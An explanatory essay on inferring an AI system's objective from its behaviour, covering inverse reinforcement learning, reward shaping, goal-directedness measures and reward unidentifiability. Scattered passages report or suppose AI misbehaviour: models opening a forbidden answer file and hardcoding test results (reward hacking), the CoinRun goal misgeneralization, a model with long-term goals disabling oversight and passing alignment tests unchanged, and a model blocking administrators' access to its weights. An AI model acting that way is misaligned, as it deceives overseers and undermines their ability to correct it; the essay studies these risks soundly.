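# Inferring an AI's Objective from Its Behaviour, and How Simple Objectives Compare with Human Motivation

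## Objectives, rewards and policies

Inferring an objective from behaviour means working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions alone. The agent can be a shopper, a foraging animal, a driver on a slip road or a computer program, and economists, psychologists and computer scientists have each built methods for the task. The problem matters in artificial intelligence because developers train the most capable systems rather than writing their goals line by line. In training, an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers until the system performs well on some measure. Nobody can simply read from those numbers what the finished system aims at, or whether it aims at anything.

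An observer watches a robot that can be in one of two rooms, A or B. At each tick of a clock the robot either stays where it is or moves to the other room, and either action always succeeds. When it starts in A, it moves to B, and it then stays there for as long as anyone watches. The observer wants to infer the robot's objective. The robot may be seeking something in B or avoiding A, or its builder may have programmed those two responses without any further aim.

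### The terms, with the robot as the example

Researchers usually describe such an agent with a *Markov decision process*, a model of action in steps. The version in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) consists of the states the agent can be in, the actions open to it, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, the probability of each starting state, a reward function and a discount factor. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. For the robot, the states are A and B, the actions are stay and move, every transition has probability 0 or 1, and the discount factor is 0.9.

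A *reward function* gives a number for each state, or for each state and action. One candidate for the robot gives 1 for each step that it begins in B and 0 for each step that it begins in A. Reward functions for real tasks quickly become complicated. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sketch one for a car joining a busy motorway. It gives +1 when an action near the junction brings the speeds of two neighbouring cars closer together and −1 when an action makes them differ more. This rewards matching speed but ignores the gaps to the cars in front and behind, so the designer has to add terms for those gaps and decide how to weight each term.

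The *discount factor* fixes how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. At 0.9, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. Adding up the discounted rewards along a whole course of action gives its *return*:

G = R₀ + 0.9 R₁ + 0.81 R₂ + 0.729 R₃ + …

A *policy* is the rule that says what the agent does in each situation. The robot's policy is "in A, move; in B, stay". Leaving chance aside, it could have had any of four policies, and the reward function that pays 1 in B ranks them like this:

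| Policy | Return starting from A | Return starting from B |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in A, stay in B | 0 | 10 |
| Move in A, stay in B | 9 | 10 |
| Stay in A, move in B | 0 | 1 |
| Move in A, move in B | 4.7 | 5.3 |

The 10 is the sum 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which equals 1/(1 − 0.9). A robot that starts in A receives no reward on its first step and then the same rewards one step later, so its discounted total is 0.9 × 10 = 9. The observed policy does at least as well as any other from either room, so it is optimal for this reward function.

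A robot that always stays put also earns 10 if it happens to start in B. Skalse and Abate call a policy optimal only if it takes a best action in every state, including states the agent never reaches, so the stay-put robot is not optimal by their definition. An observer who only saw the robot start in B could not tell the two robots apart. Such an observer has only a *trajectory*, a record of states and actions. Knowing the robot's behaviour completely means knowing its policy, which also covers situations that never came up.

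*Objective function* is the broader term. It means any rule that assigns numbers to outcomes or courses of action and that the agent is described as acting to maximise. For a haulage firm that picks the route with the lowest fuel bill, the objective function is the negative of the fuel bill. A reward function defines an objective by assigning a number to each step. A *utility function* represents an agent's preferences over outcomes by numbers. For someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, these could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 5 and 0 if only the order matters. The function need not correspond to anything in the person's head. Some sets of preferences cannot be expressed as a reward function, and Skalse and Abate cite their own earlier work for natural examples.

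Objectives also differ in how complicated they are. The *description length* of an object is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs it. "One point for every step in room B" has a short description length, while a list of unrelated scores for a million situations has a long one.

### Four things that people call the objective

In discussions of AI, "the objective" can mean any of four things. The *training objective* is the quantity that training adjusts the system to optimise, such as the share of its answers that a marking script accepts. The *learned objective* is the goal that the trained system pursues, if any. The *instruction* is the text in a prompt that tells a language model what to do. The *attributed goal* is the goal that an observer ascribes to the system after watching it.

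*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) draws three of these distinctions under other names: base objective, mesa-objective and behavioural objective. One of its examples is a bottle cap. The cap has a purpose, because someone designed it to keep water in, but it does not search for ways to do so and has no goal of its own. A neural network may also have no goal of its own, or training may have produced a network that itself runs a search, towards an objective that nobody specified. In both cases, once training ends, the training objective no longer plays a part, and the system's outputs depend on the computation that training produced.

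An observer can attribute even to a bottle cap the goal of behaving exactly like a bottle cap, but learns nothing by doing so. Animals' goals are easier to guess usefully. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations, so someone watching a dog near unattended food can assume it wants to eat and work out what it believes. For a language model, both the drives and the beliefs are uncertain.

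All four senses of "objective" differ in an experiment by Goodfire, a startup that studies the internal workings of neural networks. As Booth describes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, the researchers gave models a series of maths puzzles, a file with the answers, and an instruction not to open the file. The training objective was correct answers, however obtained, and ordinary training taught the models to open the file almost every time. An observer who saw only the marks would attribute an aim of solving the puzzles, while one who saw the file being opened would attribute an aim of cheating. The peeking alone does not show what objective the models learned. They may have come to pursue high marks, or correct answers with the least effort, or they may simply have picked up a habit of opening files of that kind. The models were roughly a three-hundredth of the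 size of the leading systems, so their rate of peeking is no guide to what larger models do.

Hubinger and colleagues distinguish two points at which an AI's objective can depart from what its developers intended. *Outer alignment* is the problem of making the training objective match what the developers want, and *inner alignment* is the problem of making the learned objective match the training objective. The answer file case is an outer alignment failure because the marking scheme rewarded looking at the file, so we can explain it without assuming that the AI learned a strange objective.

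### Revealed preference and inverse reinforcement learning

Economists faced a version of the observer's problem long before robots existed, because they explained purchases by utility, which nobody can see. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed starting from the purchases instead, an approach now called *revealed preference*. If a shopper can afford either fish or lamb and buys fish, the choice reveals a preference for fish. If the same shopper buys lamb the next day, with fish still affordable, no single fixed ranking of the two explains both purchases. A shopper's choices are therefore evidence about their preferences, and can also be evidence against the assumption that those preferences are stable.

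*Inverse reinforcement learning* extends the idea to agents that act in steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that earns a high return under a given reward function. The inverse problem is to find the reward function from a given policy. Russell posed this problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). According to Arora and Doshi, he had models of human and animal behaviour in mind, because the rewards that drive people and animals are hard to specify by hand. He also argued that a reward function transfers to new surroundings better than a policy does. For example, suppose someone swaps the robot's controls, so that "move" now keeps it where it is and "stay" takes it to the other room. If the robot starts in A and keeps following the old policy, it will stay in A forever. Someone who knows that B is the rewarded room can work out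 the new policy at once.

Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its first formal treatment in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer receives a Markov decision process without its reward function, along with either the agent's whole policy or a finite set of trajectories, and must find a reward function that makes the behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell had two uses in mind: learning a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward function a natural system is optimising. They also noticed that many reward functions usually meet this condition, including the one that is zero everywhere, since every policy is then optimal.

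To keep the search manageable, many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the researcher picks beforehand,

R = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + w_kφ_k,

where each φ measures something about the situation, such as speed or distance, and only the weights w are unknown. An early and well-known success, which Arora and Doshi recount, recovered an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features of helicopter flight and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the result, which learned advanced manoeuvres. Other researchers predicted the routes of taxi drivers in much the same way.

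The main difference from the economists' problem is time. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, observe that work on eliciting preferences typically looks at single decisions, whereas inverse reinforcement learning looks at long sequences. In a sequence, an action can be right even if it is worthless in itself. The robot's move out of A earns nothing on that step, just as staying would have, and only the later steps justify it. Steinhardt and Evans give an extreme example in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning. Someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that concludes that this person enjoys boring tasks will predict their actions correctly 99 per cent of the time, but it will be wrong about what they want, which is what it was meant to infer.

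Whether that error matters depends on what the inferred reward is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish between imitating an expert and understanding what an agent wants. If the aim is imitation, the inferred reward need not match the expert's real preferences as long as the imitation works, so it is enough that the helicopter flies properly. If the aim is understanding, a false inferred reward has failed even if it predicts behaviour well. Most questions about the objectives of AI systems are of this second kind, so the helicopter's success is weaker evidence for them than it may seem.

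Every such method also needs an assumption about the *planner*, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. Ng and Russell assumed a perfect planner. But people do not choose perfectly, and *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) questions whether the classical assumptions hold for agents built on language models.

### Why the answer matters for AI

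Two systems that behave alike in every test may still behave differently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learns to reach the doors in mazes where every door is red. It might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it is tested in a maze with blue doors and some other red object.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a real case of this kind in the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns its reward by touching a coin, which was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. Unlike in the answer-file experiment, the training objective was what the designers wanted, and the problem was in what the agent learned.

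Counting coins would not have revealed the problem. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent that had trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right end still collected it in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava could plausibly account for the small difference, so its score is weak evidence that it was pursuing coins.

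How to fix an agent that misses the coin depends on why it misses. If it dies or gets stuck on the way, it presumably needs more practice. If it is heading for the right-hand wall instead, more practice on the same levels will only make it better at reaching the wall, so it needs to train on different levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins scattered over the rightmost fifth of each level during training, and the resulting agent went for the coin wherever it lay.

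For language models, the candidate motives are more worrying and much harder to separate. Developers often see *reward hacking*, in which a model gets reward in a way they did not intend, such as by writing the expected test results straight into a program. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes three kinds of motive that would all produce this behaviour in training. The model might want reward, or influence over its later behaviour, for its own sake. It might want influence as a means to some long-term goal of its own. Or it might have no unified aim, only a bundle of habits that happened to be rewarded. After release, these motives should lead to different behaviour. A model with a long-term goal would have a reason to disable the systems that oversee it, and a capable reward-seeker would look for new ways to get what it seeks,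 while a bundle of habits is unlikely to produce a competent plan for anything unprecedented. The post argues from a causal diagram, not experimental results, and acknowledges that it leaves out how a model's own reflection might change its motives, which could turn out to be the dominant cause.

If the argument is even roughly right, penalising visible misconduct may be enough for a model that is a bundle of habits, but far from enough for one with a long-term goal, which could behave well in tests and keep that goal. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* raises the same worry about safety training in general, that a model's scores on alignment tests may improve while its underlying motives stay the same.

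## When behaviour counts as pursuing a goal

Any behaviour maximises some function. An observer can write a reward function that gives the two-room robot 1 for moving when in A, 1 for staying when in B and 0 for anything else, and the robot maximises it perfectly. A broken robot that shuttles between the rooms forever also perfectly maximises a function that rewards shuttling. Saying that a system "maximises something" therefore rules out no behaviour. This is the *triviality problem*, and any test of whether a system pursues a goal has to avoid it.

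*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that any system can be interpreted as pursuing a goal optimally. In its model, a system receives inputs and produces outputs, and an observer attributes to it beliefs about its surroundings and a goal, defined as an event that counts as success. The attribution is permissible if, were the beliefs true, no other behaviour would make success more likely. A permissible attribution always exists, but it may be trivial. For example, an observer can always suppose the system believes it will succeed whatever it does, so that no behaviour is better than any other. Requiring a goal for which the observed behaviour is the only optimal one hardly helps, because every deterministic system has such a goal, even a doorbell.

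### Dennett's intentional stance

One reason to attribute a goal to a system is that doing so can help predict what the system will do next. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes this approach as the *intentional stance* and compares it with two other ways of making predictions. In the *physical stance*, the observer uses the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics, as a cook does when she foresees what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. In the *design stance*, the observer ignores the physical makeup and assumes that the system will do what its maker built it to do, which is how people know when an alarm clock will ring without opening it. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

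The stance works especially well for a chess program. Nobody can work out the program's next move from the currents in its circuits, and few opponents know its code. But an opponent can immediately predict that the program won't take a knight by assuming that it wants to win and knows the capture would lose it a rook.

The thermostat is a harder case. Dennett is happy to say that it turns off the boiler when it believes the room is warm enough, but anyone who knows how the switch works can make the same prediction without mentioning beliefs, and many other simple mechanisms look purposeful in the same way. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, proposes a "unity condition" for such cases. An animal seeks food in many different ways, prompted by different sights and smells, and a physiologist is unlikely to find anything that those movements share with each other but not with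 the animal's other movements. Saying that the animal is looking for food identifies what they have in common. A thermostat has one mechanism that does one thing, so by this standard, saying that it wants something adds very little.

The intentional stance adds nothing to an observer's predictions about a stone. The observer could say that a stone on a hillside wants to stay where it is and knows that lying still will keep it there. This predicts that the stone will stay put, but the observer could already predict that from its weight and the friction of the ground. If somebody kicks the stone, the observer has to invent a new desire to explain why it moved, but can still use the same physics to predict its motion.

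Dennett concludes that anything the strategy predicts reliably and in detail is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He holds that belief is objective, although an observer can detect it only by adopting the stance and seeing how well it works. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, read the stance more modestly, as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about what the system really is. They also give reasons not to trust an observer's impression that something has a goal. In a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, people who watched triangles and circles move on a screen described a scene of pursuit, conflict and escape. Fluent language invites such readings even more strongly than moving shapes do. A useful test for goals must therefore be able to give a score of zero, however purposeful the system looks.

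Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, propose a standard other than prediction. They check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its being a rational agent. For a decision problem in which the agent sees only part of its surroundings, they ask whether the system's internal states can be interpreted as beliefs about the hidden part, and whether its actions are the best ones given those beliefs. This check uses more than outward behaviour, but consistency is still fairly easy to achieve. McGregor and colleagues note that a closely related test has weak conditions and that more than one interpretation of a system can pass it.

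### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical measure. It defines a system as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that we can predict the system's behaviour well by assuming it is optimising that function. In the paper's example, a mouse is at the centre of a small grid, with a piece of cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse can see where the cheese is, then goes left or right. If it heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the calculation goes as follows.

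1. Fix a utility function. Here it gives +1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it does not.
2. For each level of success that a mouse could reach, build the policy that assumes least. Many policies can reach the same average. One mouse might never miss cheese on the left and often miss it on the right, for instance, but the utility function gives no reason to expect such a quirk. The method therefore takes the most random policy at each level, the one with the highest *entropy*. In this grid these policies all have the form

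   P(towards the cheese) = e^β / (e^β + e^−β),

   where β measures competence. At β = 0 the mouse tosses a coin, and at high β it nearly always finds the cheese.
3. Pick the policy from this family that best predicts the real mouse. It is the one with β = log 2, or about 0.69, which gives a probability of exactly 0.8.
4. Score the prediction by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did, which is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Then subtract the score for guessing at random, log ½ = −0.69.

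The result, 0.19, is the mouse's *maximum entropy goal-directedness* towards cheese. The same sum for other mice gives:

| How often the mouse heads for the cheese | Score |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

The last row looks odd, since a mouse that always runs from the cheese gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent avoidance is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success, and they point out that anyone who objects could put a minus sign on the score for avoidance. They interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the behaviour is goal-directed and not purely random. The maximum therefore rises with the number of decisions and options, because a longer record can contain more evidence.

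Letting the competence parameter β vary also keeps the choice of units for utility from affecting the rating. Doubling every utility, so that the cheese is worth +2 and its absence −2, changes nothing about the mouse, but a method that uses the formula above with β fixed at 1 will rate the mouse as more goal-directed. For a mouse that always finds the cheese, the average log-probability would improve from −0.13 to −0.018. If β can vary, its best-fitting value halves when the utilities double, which cancels the change of units.

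A system that cannot affect a quantity always scores zero on it. If nothing the mouse does changes the weather, every policy it could follow brings the same expected amount of sunshine. The most random of these policies is to choose each move at random, with equal probability. Predicting the mouse's moves by assuming it seeks sunshine is then the same as guessing at random, so the mouse scores zero. A thermostat wired to a boiler can score highly on room temperature, but if someone cuts the wire it scores zero, even if the switch goes on clicking exactly as before. The stone scores zero on everything, because it has only one option at each moment and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

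#### Keeping the trivial answer out

None of this solves the triviality problem by itself. If the utility function can reward the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including the broken robot's. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing in advance which variables the function may depend on and leaving out actions, so it can reward only results such as the location of the mouse or what happens to the cheese. They mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. Excluding actions matters a great deal for language models because their actions are text, and measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own output would reveal very little.

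The method also works when the goal is unknown. The observer searches a class of utility functions and keeps the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried both versions in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without falling off a cliff along the top row, while a wind sometimes blows it upwards. As they mixed more random moves into a good policy, both scores fell towards zero, as they should. They then made the task easier by widening the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true reward function fell, because succeeding at an easy task is weaker evidence of trying. The score from the wider search stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so looked strongly directed towards a narrower goal that rewarded only those.

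That second experiment also shows a weakness, since the best-scoring utility function was not the one the policy was constructed to be optimal for. In a related result, MacDermott and colleagues prove that if an agent can affect a target only through some intermediate thing, it scores at least as high on the intermediate thing as on the target. An agent that aims at a result next week will therefore also seem to aim at an intermediate result tomorrow, and we cannot tell from the score alone which of the two it wants for its own sake.

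The score also applies only to the situations where it was measured. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand wall would have looked directed towards coins on its training levels, because the coin was always at that wall. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if a different first move leads them to spend their time in different places. A low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong thing, so MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence for a goal is not evidence that there is none.

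### Allowing for ability

A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time may not care much about cheese. It may also care a great deal and have a poor nose. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, object that earlier measures run the two together, and they define goal-directedness as the propensity to use the capabilities one has towards a given goal. Their formula is

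goal-directedness = (actual performance − baseline) / (performance its capabilities allow − baseline),

where the baseline is the performance of an agent that acts at random. Suppose a system scores 7 on a task, random actions would score 2, and the system could score 10 if it used its abilities to the full. Its goal-directedness is (7 − 2)/(10 − 2) = 0.625. A weaker system that also scores 7, but could not have done better, gets (7 − 2)/(7 − 2) = 1. If the mouse's nose is right only 80 per cent of the time and it always follows its nose, it too gets 1, although it managed just 0.19 out of a possible 0.69 on the other measure.

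The hard part is finding out what a system could do if it tried. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that break up into smaller ones, and measured ability by performance on the smaller tasks. In one task, a language model had to choose the two blocks that would make the tallest tower. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of around 10 per cent. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. The researchers then simulated 10,000 times which blocks a model with those estimation errors would choose. The simulations gave the performance expected at full ability, which is used in the formula's denominator. Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. A third also required the model to build those towers while some actions failed at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages interrupted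 it. A fourth combined the other three.

They tested eight models in March and April 2025: three of Google's Gemini models (1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash), three of OpenAI's GPT models (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo and 4o), and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, even though no task involved more than five blocks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall on the tasks that required measuring was small enough that it could have been due to chance. The most common failing was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them.

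The measure separated effort from skill. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building an arrangement they were given, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan it, so their scores dropped. The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across the four tasks and mostly matched how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down, which is some evidence of a stable trait. Prompts had a moderate effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer did not matter made them worse, but encouragement did not bring it up to the level its abilities allowed.

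The models tested are all old by now, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length before answering because those models kept inventing the environment's replies. The scores are therefore no guide to current systems, though the method still applies to them. A deeper limit is that the method only measures pursuit of the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show whether a model is pursuing a different goal or none. For example, developers often train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be serving that aim very well, or its lapses may serve no aim at all.

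### Adding evidence from inside the model

A mistaken belief can make a goal-directed system look aimless, just as a poor sense of smell can. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* describes an attempt to account for this by reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity. The researchers gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time.

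The researchers first tested the model's behaviour. It chose fewer optimal moves as the grids grew larger and more crowded, but rotating or mirroring a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. When there was a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every trial. When the researchers removed the door but left the now useless key, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of trials, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned from games in its training data that keys mean progress. An observer who saw only those trials might have concluded that collecting keys was one of the model's goals.

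The team then trained *probes*, small classifiers meant to recover information from a network's internal activity. The best kind identified the contents of about 70 per cent of the squares. It usually placed the model and the goal slightly off their true positions, by less than two squares on average. The researchers used this recovered map to recheck the moves that were wrong on the real grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of those moves were right on the recovered map, which suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map and not from a failure to pursue the goal.

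The figure was highest, at 88.4 per cent, in fairly open grids, where several moves are often equally good and a wrong move is more likely to match the recovered map by luck. Over all moves, the model's choices fit the real grid better than the recovered map. When the researchers altered the model's internal activity directly, its choices changed only if they altered every layer at once, so they could not show that the model uses the recovered map to choose its moves. They also recovered mostly beliefs. The prompt supplied the goal, so the experiment is evidence about how well the model pursued an assigned goal and leaves open whether it has any of its own.

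### The objection that goals are in the eye of the beholder

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that these scores cannot be refined into measurements of an objective property. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits a system, and the observer chooses the model. They support this argument with variations on the mouse example.

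In the first variation there is no cheese. Every way of moving is then equally good for getting cheese, so a mouse searching for it looks the same as one that is wandering. In another variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes, so random and optimal behaviour are again the same.

Maximum entropy goal-directedness is zero both in the grid without cheese and in the black hole case. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest possible score without cheese, so strictly speaking all behaviours there are equally goal-directed. That is true, but it matters little if the score measures evidence, because a grid without cheese provides none, and adding cheese would fix that. They are less sure that the measure can handle the black hole, since the answer may depend on what it means to "affect" the outcome. Once the utility function is fixed,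 the definition gives an answer. If utility depends only on ending up in the black hole, every policy has the same utility and the score is zero. If it also depends on the route, the score may be higher, but the observer is then asking about a different goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard grant that the capability-adjusted measure could in theory deal with such cases. But actual performance, random performance and the best possible performance are all equal in these cases, so the formula gives 0 divided by 0. This undefined result is acceptable when a test cannot distinguish trying from not trying, provided that nobody reports it as a low score.

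Their point about how finely to describe a goal is much harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, some ingredient of it, or relief from hunger. It may want to eat now, or to claim the cheese and eat later. Experiments can separate any two descriptions that predict different behaviour. If the mouse runs just as eagerly to a piece of bread, that favours "relief from hunger" over "any cheese". But each experiment only decides between the descriptions somebody thought to compare, and an observer can always add another untested condition. Neither measure supplies the candidate descriptions, and each gives the same score to two candidates that predict the same behaviour in every test.

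In a further case, two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other. If one moves away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and the answer depends on what the first mouse expects the second to do. The diagrams behind maximum entropy goal-directedness assume a single agent whose surroundings do not reason about it. Researchers can replace them with models from game theory, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This gap is practical as well as philosophical, because many AI systems already work alongside people and other AI systems.

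Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system will help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two artificial sorting tasks, then tried to tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. Their classifiers did no better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not directly encode goals. The evidence is weak for such a general claim, because sorting data points is very different from pursuing a goal, and the classifiers may have been too weak to find what was there, as Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge. The probes of GPT-OSS-20B used the network's activity during a task rather than its weights, and they did find roughly where the goal was.

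The strongest part of the objection is that every score depends on choices the observer makes, but this does not make the scores arbitrary. Once two researchers have agreed on the variables, the utility functions and the test environment, they should get the same number for the same mouse, and the mouse's later behaviour could prove them wrong. This is compatible with Dennett's position, since he thinks that the patterns are real even if they are visible only from the intentional stance. However, the researchers cannot claim that they would get the same number with different variables.

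Rajcic and Søgaard would keep the measures, but they want researchers to state their assumptions openly and rely more on realistic simulations, where they can watch how behaviour unfolds without first deciding what the goal is. One of their examples is a language model that may be trying to block administrators' access to its own weights. An operator could vary the server, the reason for the access and the drawbacks of blocking it, and record when the model blocks it. The operator could then use this record to predict the blocking and guard against it, even if nobody could agree on how to describe the model's goal.

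## Why many reward functions fit the same behaviour

Two different goals can produce the same behaviour in every test an observer runs, and better data do not always distinguish them. Infinitely many reward functions would still fit even if the agent made no mistakes and the observer knew its whole policy, how its environment works and how strongly it discounts the future, which is more than anyone knows about a real agent.

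### Four changes that leave the best policy alone

The two-room robot moves from A to B and stays there. A reward of 1 for each step that it begins in B explains this, but so does a reward of zero everywhere, as Ng and Russell noticed. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of experiments can rule out the zero reward. An agent with that reward has nothing to gain from any action, so it may behave exactly like an agent that wants to be in B.

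Multiplying the reward by a positive number doesn't change the order of the policies either. If the reward in B is 100 instead of 1, every return is 100 times as large. Adding a constant also preserves the order, because an extra 3 on every step raises every return by 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30. But the increase is the same for every policy only because the robot runs forever. If it could switch itself off and receive nothing from then on, subtracting 3 from every step would leave it with −2 per step in B, and switching off would become its best choice.

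The remaining change is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proposed as a safe way to give a learning agent extra rewards as hints. Pick any number Φ for each state, called its potential, and define a new reward

R′ = R + 0.9 Φ(next state) − Φ(state).

Let Φ be 5 for room B and 0 for room A. Moving from A to B used to pay 0 and now pays 0 + 4.5 − 0 = 4.5. Staying in B pays 1 + 4.5 − 5 = 0.5, moving from B to A pays 1 + 0 − 5 = −4, and staying in A still pays 0. Other potentials give other rewards:

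| Potentials | Stay in A | A to B | Stay in B | B to A | A natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original reward) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Likes being in B |
| Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 5 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 | −4 | Mostly likes arriving in B |
| Φ(A) = 0, Φ(B) = 10 | 0 | 9 | 0 | −9 | Likes arriving, hates leaving |
| Φ(A) = 9, Φ(B) = 10 | −0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 | Dislikes breaking its routine |

All four rewards have the same best policy. With Φ(B) = 5, a robot that starts in A and follows that policy collects 4.5 on arrival and then 0.5 per step, a return of 4.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 9, just as before. If it starts in B, its return is 5 instead of 10, but every other policy also loses 5 from that start. The reason is that the added terms cancel. Along any course through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they come to

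(0.9Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + 0.9(0.9Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each later potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the potential of the starting state remains, and the robot cannot change where it started.

Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of added reward is safe in every environment. Suppose a designer gives the robot an extra reward of 4.5 each time it arrives in B but subtracts nothing when it leaves. Starting from A, the robot then earns 28.4 by shuttling between the rooms, but only 13.5 by moving to B and staying there. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a real case in which a simulated cyclist, given a badly designed bonus, learned to ride in circles.

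Watching an agent learn may not reveal its reward function. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for a broad class of learners, an agent that receives shaped rewards behaves exactly like one that receives the original rewards but starts with different estimates of how good each action is. An observer who does not know those initial estimates cannot tell the two apart, even with a record of every step of training.

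### When the ambiguity matters

Amin and Singh divide the problem into two parts. *Representational unidentifiability* covers the zero reward and rewards that differ only in scale or by an added constant. An agent that values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave the same in every environment as one that values them at 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, so both sets of numbers represent the same incentives. *Experimental unidentifiability* arises when two rewards lead to the same behaviour in the environment the observer used but would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

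One example is an agent in a maze that always takes the shortest path to a square x. The only reward may be at x, or there may also be a smaller reward at another square, y, which the agent passes through whenever a shortest path allows it. Both explanations fit the agent's whole policy. Rearranging the walls can help tell the two explanations apart. In one new layout, the agent settles for y if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four steps away.

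Whether potential shaping is harmful depends on how the observer writes down the reward. If the 4.5 is for arriving in B, the policy that maximises the shaped reward is the right one however the robot's controls work, provided the discount factor stays the same. But the observer might attach the 4.5 to the command "move" when the robot gives it in A. With normal controls that command always leads to B, so the robot's behaviour can't show which version is right. If the controls are then swapped so that "move" keeps the robot where it is, the best policy under the command-based reward is to stay in A and repeat "move" forever, which gives a return of 45 but earns nothing on the original reward.

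In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove that when rewards can depend on where an action leads, behaviour constrains only the average reward over the action's possible outcomes. It does not constrain the reward for outcomes that cannot happen. If the consequences of every action later change, a reward function that fitted the old behaviour perfectly can make any policy look optimal.

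They also work out what an unlimited supply of each kind of data would leave open:

| What the observer has | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| The whole policy of a perfect agent that takes every equally good action with some probability | Any change that keeps the same actions best |
| The whole policy of a noisily rational agent | Potential shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
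| Trajectories of a noisily rational agent | The same, plus the reward for steps the agent can never reach |
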